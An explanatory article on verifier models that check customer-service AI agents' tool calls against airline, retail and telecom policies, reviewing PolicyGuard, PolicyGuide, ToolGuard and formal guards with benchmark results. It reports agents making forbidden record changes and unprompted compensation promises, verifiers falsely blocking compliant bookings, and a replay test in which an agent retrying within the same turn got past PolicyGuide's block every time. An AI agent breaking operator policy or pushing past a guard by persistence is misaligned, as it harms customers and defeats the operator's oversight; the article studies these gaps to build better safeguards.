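# Can a verifier model that reads the whole conversation judge an AI agent's policy compliance without distorting the agent's behaviour?

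## Agents, written policies and the second model that checks them

In AI research, a customer-service agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) that talks to customers and can also act on an organisation's records. It acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching for flights, looking up a customer's profile or cancelling a reservation. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the model reads the result as text before its next step. The organisation also supplies a policy, a written set of rules for what the agent may do and what it must do beforehand, usually included in the instructions that precede the conversation.

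Models given a written policy still break it. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, through simulated airline and retail conversations. In 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones, the models, running without any safeguard, changed records in a task where the policy allowed no change. One remedy is to have a second model, the verifier, check the first, which is then called the acting agent or simply the agent. The verifier reads the conversation, judges whether the agent's next step complies with the policy, and can block that step or tell the agent what to do instead. Most of the direct evidence on verifiers dates from 2026 and comes from conversations with simulated customers.

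### One booking, two conversations

Much of this research uses an airline policy from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) about a fictional airline and a fictional shop. The policy caps a reservation at five passengers, limits when a customer may cancel a cheap ticket, and requires the agent to ask about travel insurance. Before changing the booking database, the agent must list the action's details and obtain an explicit "yes". The booking software enforces a few rules itself, for instance by rejecting a payment method missing from the customer's profile. According to the policy, the software does not check others, including the cancellation rules, so compliance with those depends on the agent.

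The agent's tool calls are either read-only or mutating. Read-only calls, such as a flight search, return information without changing any records. Mutating calls change a record, and the airline agent has six of them: booking a trip, cancelling one, changing its flights, changing its passengers, changing its bags, and issuing a compensation certificate.

A customer wants a morning flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has looked up the customer's profile, searched for flights, taken the passenger's name and date of birth, asked about bags and insurance, and learned which card to charge. In one version, the agent summarizes the whole booking, including the flight, cabin, price and card, and calls the booking tool after the customer answers "yes". In the other version, the agent skips the summary and calls the booking tool as soon as it knows which card to charge.

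The two calls are identical, but only the confirmed booking complies with the policy. The rule about the "yes" is a process-level requirement, meaning that compliance can be checked only against the dialogue or earlier lookups, not the arguments of the call.

### The verifier loop

Without a verifier, every tool call goes straight from the agent to the software that runs it. A verifier sits between the two, and the loop runs as follows:

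1. The agent proposes a tool call. If the call is read-only, it goes through at once.
2. If the call is mutating, the software holds it and sends the verifier the pending call, the policy and the conversation so far.
3. The verifier returns a verdict, which is either a pass or a block.
4. After a pass, the tool runs and the record changes. After a block, the record stays as it was, and the agent receives a remediation message, a short text about what is missing or what to do next.
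5. The agent reads that message and carries on, perhaps by asking the customer a question, looking something up or proposing the call again.

For the unconfirmed booking, a good remediation message would tell the agent to read out the full booking and ask for a "yes". Once the customer agrees, the agent proposes the same call again. The verifier now passes it, and the customer has noticed only one extra question.

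*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) is the most direct test of this loop so far. Its verifier reads the full conversation before each tool call that would change data, and if it blocks the call, it sends the agent a message about how to fix the problem. With the verifier added, the share of 50 simulated airline tasks that succeeded in all four trials rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4 as the agent, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

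Adding a second model does not automatically bring such gains. Im also had a model check the agent's changes to the records before they were made, in three increasingly strict configurations, and found no significant fall in forbidden changes. The checking model received only a summary of the evidence, which left out facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication. In the conversations Im traced, it rejected valid requests because those facts were missing.

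### What the benchmarks score

In τ-bench a language model also plays the customer. It follows a hidden script that gives it an identity, a request and some preferences, and it cannot see the agent's tool calls. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that the policy allows only one final state of the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected state and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts, such as the size of a refund. The agent succeeds at the task only if both checks pass. No human has to grade the dialogue, and its wording can vary between runs.

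*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) keeps the airline and retail tasks and adds a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, for example to switch a phone's airplane mode on or off. Annotators found that the simulated customer made a mistake in 47 of 100 airline conversations, and in 13 the mistake made the task impossible to complete. In telecom, where the state of the mock phone constrains what the customer can report, they found mistakes in 8 of 50 conversations, and in 3 the mistake made the task impossible. Some failures on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about the agent or the verifier.

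Each task is either a refusal task or an action task. In a refusal task, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. In an action task, the agent should make a change after completing the required steps. Kang and colleagues count 24 refusal tasks and 26 action tasks among the 50 in the airline domain. An agent can therefore fail by making a forbidden change or by refusing to make one that it should have made.

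The scoring is lenient in two places that matter for judging a verifier. The first is the refusal tasks. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models and continuously runs the airline tasks on them, notes on its *τ²-Bench* page that an agent that refused every request would pass these tasks as well as one that applied the rule. A verifier that only made the agent more likely to refuse would therefore raise the refusal score, so that score has to be read alongside the action score.

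Comparing the final databases cannot show whether an agent met process-level requirements, because a booking made without the customer's confirmation leaves the same database as a confirmed one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks after skipping the confirmation. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8 to 17% of the mutating calls in the airline domain involved a policy violation even though the final database was correct. Some evaluators also check the dialogue. Kang and colleagues say their score combines the database with plain-language assertions about what the agent did, whereas OpenRouter treats those assertions only as notes and has no model read the transcript.

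Current models still fail some of these tasks. On OpenRouter's leaderboard of November 2026, the best model passed 80.0% of the airline tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports higher scores on a corrected version of the benchmark, mostly between 0.82 and 0.94 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash across the three domains, but the same model scored between 0.28 and 0.61 on newly generated, harder tasks. Scores from different papers seldom match, partly because each team chooses its own model to play the customer. The tasks have also changed. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind all three versions of the benchmark, released *τ³-Bench*, which corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older domains and added banking and voice.

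### Counting only what works every time

The same agent can handle the same customer correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. OpenRouter gives an example in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, serves a customer who has no insurance and wants to cancel a basic economy ticket more than 24 hours after booking. In one run the agent cited the 24-hour rule and refused. In another it cancelled the ticket and promised a refund of $208. An average over runs would give this agent partial credit, but an airline that handles the request thousands of times needs the agent to apply the rule consistently.

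Yao and colleagues therefore proposed PASS^k, the chance that a task succeeds in all of k repeated trials, averaged over the tasks. If a task ran n times and succeeded c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of c. A task that succeeded in three of four trials has a PASS^1 of 3/4. Its PASS^2 is 3/6, because three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, and its PASS^4 is 0.

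Two agents with the same PASS^1 can have very different PASS^4 scores. Suppose each attempts four tasks, four times each. One agent succeeds three times out of four on every task, while the other succeeds every time on three tasks and never on the fourth. Both have a PASS^1 of 0.75, but the first has a PASS^4 of 0 and the second a PASS^4 of 0.75. When Kang and colleagues added their verifier to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its PASS^1 barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.695, but its PASS^4 rose by 12 points because its successes were more concentrated on the same tasks.

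### Names for the verifier's errors

PASS^k describes the agent and the verifier together. Separate terms describe how well the verifier alone detects violations. A false pass occurs when the verifier allows a step that breaks the policy, such as the unconfirmed booking. A false block occurs when it stops a step that complies, such as the confirmed booking.

Suppose the agent proposes 100 bookings, and in 10 of them the customer never said yes. An imaginary verifier handles them like this:

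| | Verifier passes | Verifier blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 90 confirmed bookings | 81 correct passes | 9 false blocks |
| 10 unconfirmed bookings | 2 false passes | 8 correct blocks |

Recall is the share of violations that the verifier blocks, 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of compliant steps that it passes, 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of its blocks that stop a real violation, 8 of 17, or 47%. So even with respectable recall and specificity, more than half of this verifier's blocks stop compliant bookings.

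Precision also falls as the agent errs less often. If only 1 booking in 100 lacked the "yes", the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 7%, so about 93% of the verifier's messages would go to an agent with nothing to correct.

### Two separate demands

An organisation that installs a verifier needs its verdicts to be right, so that the verifier stops the unconfirmed booking and lets the confirmed one through. Delivering a verdict must also not make the agent's behaviour worse where it was already right. Such a failure is called contamination, which means a change in the agent's behaviour that the verifier causes and that does not correct a real violation.

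After the verifier blocks the unconfirmed booking, the agent reads out the summary and asks for a "yes". This is the correction the verifier is meant to produce. If the agent also asks again about insurance, which the customer has already declined, or starts asking permission before every flight search, or gives up and transfers the customer to a human, the extra change is contamination, even though the verdict was right.

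An agent can still serve users poorly when a safeguard accurately blocks its violations. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on τ-bench in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding rests on a single study. Without matching results for unsupervised agents, it also cannot show how much of the failure the blocking itself caused.

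A verifier that passed everything would never distort the agent's behaviour, but it would be useless. Kang and colleagues found two false passes that did no damage. The verifier let through a payment that a gift card could not cover and a change to a flight that did not exist, but the booking system rejected both calls, and the tasks succeeded in all four trials. Counting blocks would not have separated the helpful interventions from the harmful ones. In one task the verifier blocked the agent nine times, partly over a real violation and partly over needless disclosures, and the agent succeeded in all four trials, compared with three of four without the verifier. In another, a false block on a clear "yes" contributed to the loss of three trials out of four, on a task that the agent had always completed alone.

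## What the verifier reads and when it is called

A verifier can reason well about everything it is given and still fail to stop a violation. It may never receive the fact that decides the case, or the software may not call it when the agent breaks the rule. Both problems come from how developers connect the verifier to the agent, so a more capable model would not solve them.

### The same call after different conversations

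A guard that sees only the pending call cannot tell the confirmed booking from the unconfirmed one. Kang and colleagues, who built PolicyGuard, worked out how much accuracy such a guard must lose. In their notation, A is the pending call and H is the history, meaning the dialogue and the earlier tool calls with their results. Y is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it does not. The chance that the call complies, given the history and the call, is

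p(H, A) = Pr(Y = 1 | H, A).

The guard sees only A and returns a score g(A) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the call complies. The penalty for a wrong estimate is the squared difference (Y − g(A))², known as the Brier loss. If E stands for the average over all cases, the lowest average penalty that any such guard can achieve is

E[p(H, A)(1 − p(H, A))] + E[Var(p(H, A) | A)].

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history, for example when a customer's answer is ambiguous. The second term is the excess risk, which is the extra error from leaving the history out. Var(p(H, A) | A) is the variance of the chance of compliance across all histories that end in the same call. It is zero only when the call has the same chance of complying in all of those histories.

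The proof is short. For one particular history and call, Y is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expected penalty for a score g is

p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g² = p(1 − p) + (p − g)².

The guard can reduce only (p − g)², not p(1 − p). Because it must give the same score to every history that ends in the same call, the best score is the average of p over those histories. The excess risk is then the mean squared distance of p from that average, which is the variance of p over those histories.

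The two bookings are the extreme case, because p is 1 after a clear "yes" and 0 without one. Suppose an agent proposes the same booking in 100 conversations, and the customer has confirmed it in 90 of them. A guard that reads the full history could in principle make no errors. Without the history, the best score is 0.9 for every call, which gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and all of that is excess risk. A guard that must give the same verdict every time will make 10 false passes if it passes every call, or 90 false blocks if it blocks every call.

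The mathematics is standard, and the same reasoning applies to any partial view of the conversation, such as the summary that Im's checking model received. Kang and colleagues add that a verifier that reads the full history can still misjudge what it reads.

Even a verifier that reads the "full" conversation misses some evidence. PolicyGuard cuts each message off at 1,500 characters to save space. And the conversation contains only the facts that someone has stated or looked up. In the gift-card case described earlier, no tool result supported the agent's claim that the card covered the fare difference.

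### How many rules depend on the history

Kang and colleagues split the airline policy by hand into 43 requirements and recorded what evidence each one needs. Fourteen are argument-level, meaning that the pending call contains enough information to check them. For example, a program can check the cap of five passengers by counting the names in the booking call. The other 29 (67%) are process-level. Of these, 15 depend on the dialogue alone, 10 on the result of an earlier lookup, and 4 on both.

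Seven of the 13 booking rules are argument-level, because the booking call lists the flights, passengers and payments in full. All five cancellation rules are process-level, because they depend on information that the cancellation call does not contain, such as when the customer booked and why they want to cancel. Three of the process-level rules are borderline, but moving them into the argument-level group would still leave 26 of the 43 rules (60%) as process-level. The count weights every rule equally, so it does not measure how often each one decides a real case.

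*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), published in August by the same team, classifies the requirements in the other two domains of τ²-Bench. None of the 28 retail requirements is argument-level, and the only argument-level requirement among the 50 in telecom is a two-gigabyte limit on a data top-up. Retail tools mostly take order and item numbers, so the order's status, its contents and the customer's balance appear only in lookup results.

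Kang and colleagues tested how much the dialogue matters by deleting every message between the customer and the agent from the verifier's input, leaving the written policy and the earlier tool calls with their results. GPT 5.4 served as both agent and verifier on the 26 airline action tasks, with four runs of each. Without the dialogue, the verifier never let a change through, so none of the 104 runs succeeded, compared with 26% when the dialogue was included.

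On the refusal tasks, where indiscriminate blocking also earns credit, the verifier without dialogue scored slightly higher, at 99.0% against 95.8%. Its instructions were to treat a required step that never happened as unmet, which probably pushed it towards blocking when it could not see a confirmation. More lenient instructions might have produced false passes instead, and the verifier would still have lacked the evidence it needed.

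The 26% success rate with the dialogue is still below the 43% that the same agent achieved on action-task runs without any guard, according to figures in Kang and colleagues' later paper. The verifier in this experiment worked from the raw policy text. The main version of PolicyGuard, which adds a checklist for each tool, reached 44%. The experiment shows that this verifier needed the dialogue to approve legitimate changes, but that it lowered the agent's success rate even when it had the dialogue.

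### Guards made of code and logic

Some guards replace all or part of the verifier model with a program. A program gives the same verdict for the same inputs, and engineers can test it before deployment. It can still give wrong verdicts if the code doesn't match the policy or receives incorrect or incomplete facts.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, which turns a policy into code that checks tool calls before the agent is deployed. A language model links each policy statement to the tools it governs and writes examples of requests that comply with or violate the statement. A model then turns the examples into tests and writes Python code for each tool, revising the code until it passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. After deployment, the code runs just before the tool does. If it finds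 a violation, it stops the call and the agent receives an explanation.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The average success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that succeeded in all ten trials rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Because all 22 were refusal tasks, the experiment could not show how much false blocks lower the success rate. When Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard with GPT 5.4 on action tasks, the success rate was 21%, against 43% without a guard.

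Part of the difficulty is translating the rules into guards. The best generated guards passed an average of 82% of 61 handwritten tests when people had linked the rules to the tools, and 75% when a model had. A faulty generated guard repeats its mistake whenever the same situation arises.

Two papers by Kang and colleagues disagree about whether ToolGuard can use the conversation. *PolicyGuard* says that ToolGuard's guards receive no chat history, which would make checks on the dialogue impossible, while *PolicyGuide* says that ToolGuard can use it. The original design, by Zwerdling and colleagues, includes the conversation history among a guard's inputs, along with the call's arguments and functions for looking up data. One of the rules they assign to the cancellation guard is that the customer must explicitly confirm.

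The released software may explain the disagreement. In the usage example for the package, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, the developer passes a guard the tool's name and arguments but not the conversation. The guards in this version can also look up data themselves. Kang and colleagues estimate that ToolGuard's guards made about 7 to 10 such lookups per action-task conversation, none of which appear in the transcript.

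These lookups can give a guard an advantage over a verifier that only reads. A guard that fetched the gift card's balance would not have had to trust the agent's arithmetic. By Kang and colleagues' count, a program with access to the arguments and the database could in principle check 24 of the 43 airline requirements. The other 19 depend at least partly on what the customer and the agent said to each other.

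Solver-aided checking translates the rules into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then tests the pending call against them. This suits rules with several alternative conditions, such as the one that allows a cancellation if the booking was made within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the booking is in business class, or the insurance covers the customer's reason. If the formulas match the rules and the values are correct, the verdict follows logically. The solver cannot consider anything the formulas leave out, so someone or something still has to decide whether the insurance covers a customer's reason.

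PCAS, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, records events and how each led to the next. It uses the chain of events behind a pending call to check that call against rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language. This gives formal guarantees about anything the rules can express, including the order of events. PCAS also records the text of messages, but Datalog cannot interpret ordinary language. According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline rules search the messages for words on a fixed list, so they can fail to detect a customer's agreement when it is worded unexpectedly.

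*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a program. When simple parsing is not enough, the model extracts the facts the program needs from the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The program checks those facts while the agent keeps working, but calls that change data must wait for the verdict. In the strictest version, a model also writes the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proves that the checking code matches it, so people need to review only the formal policy and not all the code.

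Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover errors in extracting the facts. If the model mistook "let me think about it" for consent, the proved program would correctly apply the rule to a false fact and approve the booking. With interwhen, the average success rate of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, rose from 32% to 87% on telecom tasks. Those tasks ran in solo mode, where the agent works without a simulated customer, so this result does not show how well the system recognizes consent.

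Other recent systems have similar gaps. According to *NOMOS* (2026), VeriGuard's policy code is verified in advance, but a language model still matches the agent's data to the code's inputs at run time. *LEANGUARD* (2026) translates only the "tool-enforceable subset" of the τ²-Bench policies into Lean, and two of its rules are stricter than the originals. Dantas and colleagues identify translation as the main bottleneck in their survey. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 25% to 34% of their translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language. The benchmark tested planning problems rather than company policies, so the figure does not measure the guards described here, but a proof about a mistranslated rule offers little protection in either setting.

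Checking each step separately also misses some violations. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but break the policy as a whole. One kind exceeds a cumulative limit. If an employee may approve up to $500 of refunds per customer, three $200 refunds to one customer exceed the limit even though each looks acceptable. A guard can detect this only if it sees the earlier refunds.

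### Violations that happen between calls

PolicyGuard checks only mutating calls, so an agent can promise a refund in a message without triggering the verifier, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. The airline policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer asks for it, so an unprompted offer breaks the rule as soon as the agent sends it. The verifier can block a later attempt to issue the certificate, but the customer has already read the promise.

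Zwerdling and colleagues point out that a guard attached to a tool also cannot catch an agent that refuses or forgets to use the tool when the policy requires it, because the guard runs only when the agent calls the tool.

The gap is widest in telecom support, where many repairs happen on the customer's own phone. The agent has to diagnose the fault, tell the customer which setting to change, wait for the result and test again. It may make no mutating calls during the conversation. Kang and colleagues call a requirement workflow-level if it demands an action that must follow the outcome of another required action. They count 27 workflow-level requirements among the 50 for telecom, 2 among the 43 for the airline and 1 among the 28 for retail. One telecom rule requires the agent to check that a bill has been paid before telling the customer it has. A check made before the payment call cannot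 enforce this rule, because the obligation arises after that call.

Kang and colleagues formalize the problem as intervention coverage. A conversation is on track as long as some way of finishing it would still comply with the policy. A first deviation is the agent's step that takes the conversation off track. The deviation is covered if the software calls the verifier after everything that led up to the step and before the step takes effect.

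Their theorem concerns an ideal verifier, one that never misjudges a step and whose rejections the agent cannot override. Such a verifier keeps every conversation compliant if and only if it covers every first deviation that could occur. Each conversation starts out compliant, and a verifier with full coverage rejects any step that would change that. If the verifier misses a possible first deviation, the agent can reach that point and break the rule unchecked. A later check may prevent further damage, but only after the violation has happened.

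Calling the verifier only on mutating calls is therefore enough when every possible first deviation is a mutating call. The unconfirmed booking meets this condition, since the violation occurs when the agent calls the booking tool, but the unprompted offer of compensation does not meet it. The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions and does not show how often the uncovered violations occur. It is useful in practice because it shows that developers have to consult the policy to decide when to call the verifier.

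### A verifier that follows the procedure

PolicyGuide calls its verifier after each customer message, before the agent responds. Before deployment, GPT 5.4 turns the written policy into a workflow graph that maps the steps in a compliant conversation. Each node is an action, such as asking the customer a question, looking something up, deciding between two branches or authorizing a call that changes data. The airline graph has 158 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the telecom graph 127. The researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand but did not edit the graphs.

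At each customer turn, the verifier receives the policy, the tool descriptions, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of where each of the customer's requests stands. It works as follows:

1. It identifies the open requests, adding new ones and dropping those the customer has abandoned.
2. For each request, it starts at the saved node and checks whether the conversation satisfies the condition there. Facts about the account count only if a tool result confirms them, while the customer's own choices and consent count when the customer states them.
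3. It moves forward until it reaches a condition that the conversation does not yet satisfy.
4. It tells the agent what to do to meet that condition, and ordinary software saves the new position.

In one airline example, a customer asks for a particular flight and the agent tries to book it immediately. The verifier first directs the agent to ask for the customer's ID and then to look up the profile. Over the next turns, it takes the agent through the flight search, payment, bags and insurance, then the summary and the request for a "yes". It authorizes the booking call only after these steps.

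Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested does not meet the conditions of their theorem. The agent may take several steps between customer messages, and the verifier does not see all of them in time. Most of the verifier's messages are advice, which the agent can ignore. The software stops the first unauthorized mutating call after each customer message and calls the verifier again, but it then lets further attempts through until the customer's next message.

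Kang and colleagues tested this weakness by replaying 13 saved points from airline conversations. The software stopped the first unauthorized call in every case. When they forced the agent to try again in the same turn, all 13 second attempts went through. They also ran ten retries for each case, and all 130 went through. An agent can therefore get past the guard by persisting, though one that cooperates after the first warning may never do so.

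### Results in three domains

The main comparison used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, with four trials per task. These are the PASS^4 scores:

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail, 114 tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

In telecom, where most of the procedure lies outside mutating calls, PolicyGuard made almost no difference to the score, while PolicyGuide tripled it. PolicyGuide scored 41 points higher than PolicyGuard (95% confidence interval 30 to 53). On action tasks alone, telecom PASS^4 rose from 0.04 without a guard to 0.55 with PolicyGuide.

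The evidence for the extra calls is much weaker in the other domains. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide clearly beat having no guard, but its four-point lead over PolicyGuard had an interval from −8 to 16 points. It scored higher than PolicyGuard on action tasks (0.35 against 0.19) and somewhat lower on refusal tasks (0.92 against 1.00). In retail, neither its gain over PolicyGuard nor that over the unguarded agent was statistically significant. Retail rules mostly require several facts to be true when the call is made, in no particular order, so a check then already covers them.

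PolicyGuide was also better at preventing forbidden changes when customers lied about their eligibility. On 20 airline tasks designed to test this, customers obtained a forbidden change in 20.0% of trials without a guard, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide.

PolicyGuide differs from PolicyGuard in when it calls the verifier and what the verifier works from. Kang and colleagues tested two reduced versions of PolicyGuide to separate some of the effects of these differences. One gave the graph to the agent and removed the verifier. The other kept the verifier and its schedule but replaced the graph with the plain policy text. The PASS^4 scores below use smaller test sets for retail and telecom, so the full system's scores differ from those above.

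| Domain | No guard | Graph given to the agent | Verifier with plain policy | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Retail, 40 tasks | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Telecom, 40 tasks | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.675 |

Calling the verifier often without giving it the graph brought only a modest gain. PolicyGuard scored 0.325 on the same 40 telecom tasks, one task fewer than the verifier that read the plain policy at every customer turn. Most of PolicyGuide's advantage in telecom therefore came from the graph and the saved position in it, which may help more in long dialogues. The theorem explains why the verifier has to be called before a violation, but in this experiment it also needed a clear account of which step came next.

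Giving the graph to the agent did not work as a substitute. It cut the retail score from 0.575 to 0.350 and did not improve results on action tasks in any of the three domains.

An agent can skip a step and still leave the final database correct, so Kang and colleagues also checked the order of events in the telecom conversations. Two of them independently wrote rules from the policy, such as diagnosing before repairing and testing afterwards, and then agreed on a final set. Without a guard, 28 of 160 runs reached the right outcome and followed the full procedure, compared with 21 with PolicyGuard and 90 with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuide's runs reached the right outcome 142 times, but 52 of those runs broke some part of the procedure.

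Ten of its 18 failures were errors of judgement by the verifier, which told the agent to transfer the customer to a human although the policy offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent said that a transfer was necessary but did not call the transfer tool before the customer's next message. The software scheduled no check between those two messages, which is the kind of gap the theorem describes.

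Adding more checks to close such gaps would increase running time and expense, which are already considerable. PolicyGuide called its verifier about 7.6 times per airline task, whereas Kang and colleagues report about 1.3 checks per task for PolicyGuard with the same model. PolicyGuide's conversations took 5.5 to 5.8 times as long as unguarded ones, and the verifier alone cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task. Results improved greatly in telecom, but in retail they were almost no better than the unguarded agent's on the full set of tasks.

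## How the verifier reaches a verdict, and the mistakes it makes

In PolicyGuard, each verdict comes from a single call to a language model. The model reads a prompt, assesses the pending tool call in writing and ends with a pass or a block. Most of its documented mistakes are about what counts as proof or what the policy requires.

### One verdict, step by step

When the agent tries to book the Seattle flight without a confirmation, the software holds the call and assembles the verifier's prompt. Kang and colleagues include:

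- the name of the booking tool and the arguments the agent chose
- the airline's full written policy, labelled as the authoritative source
- a checklist for the booking tool
- the conversation so far, including the results of earlier lookups
- instructions on how to judge the call and how to set out the answer

The verifier has to mark every checklist item as met or not met before it gives a verdict. A language model generates its text in order, so it can draw on these marks when it decides. For the unconfirmed booking, correct marks on some of the published items would look like this:

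| Checklist item | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| At most five passengers | The booking call names one | Met |
| Payment method is in the customer's profile | The profile lookup shows the card | Met |
| Agent searched for flights | The search results are in the conversation | Met |
| Agent offered insurance and the customer answered | The customer declined it | Met |
| Customer confirmed after seeing the full booking | The agent never summarized the booking | Not met |

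The verifier then returns a block and a message of one to three sentences. The message has to explain what is wrong and what to do next, using actual values from the conversation. Here, those values are the flight, cabin, price and card that the agent still has to confirm with the customer.

Under its prompt, the verifier may trust a value only if a tool result confirms it, whatever the customer claims, and must mark a required step as not met if it never happened. A customer who claims gold membership therefore gets no extra free bags until a profile lookup shows that status. For consent, however, the customer's own message is the proof.

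### A checklist written by a model

The airline policy runs to 167 lines, and only some of them apply to any one tool. Kang and colleagues therefore had GPT 5.4 turn the policy into a checklist for each tool, once, before deployment:

1. The model sorts the tools into read-only and mutating ones.
2. For each mutating tool, it lists hard limits, such as the cap of five passengers, and the steps that must come before the call. Each step names its evidence, which is either a particular lookup or an event in the dialogue.
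3. It writes the rules that apply across tools into a separate file for people to review. The verifier does not receive this file.
4. A model acting as reviewer compares each checklist with the policy, corrects omissions and excessive demands, and logs its changes.

The checklist is advisory, so an unmet item does not force a block if the full policy does not require it in that situation. For example, one generated item requires the customer to supply the reservation number, but the policy lets the agent find the reservation with its lookup tools. If every unmet item forced a block, the verifier would block an agent that had found the right reservation by itself. Because the policy is in the same prompt, the verifier has grounds to disregard the item.

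The checklist appears to help, although the evidence is thin. When the verifier worked from the policy text alone, 48% of the airline tasks succeeded in all four trials with GPT 5.4, 74% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the checklist raised these figures by 10, 4 and 10 percentage points, but only the gain for GPT 5.4 was statistically significant. In the other two domains, where Kang and colleagues tested only GPT 5.4, the verifier without a checklist did worse than no verifier at all, scoring 54% against 60% in retail and 15% against 19% in telecom. Adding the checklist avoided that loss.

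Kang and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the verifier the checklist but not the policy text. This version blocked 60.1% of the changes that GPT 5.4 proposed on the airline tasks, compared with 44.1% for the full version. The agent's success rate on action tasks was 28.8% with the checklist alone and 44.2% with the full version. Both versions blocked every change the agent attempted on refusal tasks, so the checklist-only version gave no extra protection there.

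Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy text, which helps the verifier recognize checklist items that do not apply. But the version without the policy text also had to block whenever any item was unmet, and that stricter rule may have caused some of the extra blocks.

Policy text can also make a model stricter. Im had models grade 120 finished conversations that two people had also labelled. The people judged 55 conversations fully correct and found a forbidden change by the agent in 11 others. Without the policy, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol failed 11 of the 55 correct conversations and passed 6 of the 11 with a forbidden change. With the policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations. GPT-4.1 mini was too lenient when given the policy, passing all 55 correct conversations but also all 11 with a forbidden change.

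The two verifiers were set up differently before the policy was added, which may explain the contrast. Kang and colleagues' stripped-down verifier had an overly strict checklist, and the policy text gave it reasons to be more lenient. Im's grader had no checklist and judged a whole conversation at once, so the policy gave a thorough model many more places to find fault. Supplying the policy therefore doesn't guarantee a balanced verifier. Developers have to test each combination of model and prompt they use, on compliant calls as well as violations.

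### What the checklist got wrong

Models both wrote and reviewed the checklist, so their agreement was weak evidence that it matched the policy. Kang and colleagues checked the airline version by hand. They looked for each of the policy's 43 requirements in the checklist, and for a basis in the policy for each of the 48 checklist items.

Of the 43 requirements checked, 34 were stated exactly, 8 were covered only in part and 1 was missing. The missing rule forbids changing cabin class once the customer has flown any flight in the reservation. One of the partial matches included the charge for a cabin upgrade but left out the refund for a downgrade.

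Two of the 48 items, on the other hand, had no basis in the policy. One required a check that the reservation belonged to the customer. The other required the agent to tell the customer, before acting, how long refunds take, which the policy only describes. Three more items were partly stricter than the policy. The model also miscopied a number, giving gold members in business class three free checked bags instead of four, and the error appeared more than once.

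Most of these errors push the verifier towards false blocks. For example, if it relied on the wrong bag allowance, it would block a booking that correctly listed a fourth bag as free. The missing cabin rule could instead make the verifier more likely to allow a forbidden change, because it removes a helpful reminder. In both cases the correct rule is still in the policy text, but the verifier won't necessarily detect the conflict and follow the policy.

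The system's builders did the audit themselves, and they compared documents without testing the verifier's behaviour. Their count therefore measures how faithful the checklist was, but not how many wrong verdicts its errors caused. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate checklists, and tested both with Gemini as agent and verifier. Of the 26 action tasks, 10 succeeded in both trials with the Sonnet checklist and 9 with the Gemini one. A verifier with no checklist also scored 9, so this small test gives little reason to prefer either model for writing the checklist.

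### Trusting the agent's own claims

Kang and colleagues read through selected verdicts together with the dialogue, the verifier's written reasons and the booking system's response. Because they chose the cases, the results show how mistakes happen but not how often. (How to estimate error rates is the subject of "Measuring the verifier's error on policy-sensitive turns".)

The false passes that were found happened because the verifier accepted the agent's claims. In the gift-card case, the agent claimed that a card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference, and the verifier allowed the change although the balance was actually too low. In the nonexistent-flight case, the agent claimed that flight HAT352 was available on the customer's date, and the verifier passed the call without a search result to support that claim.

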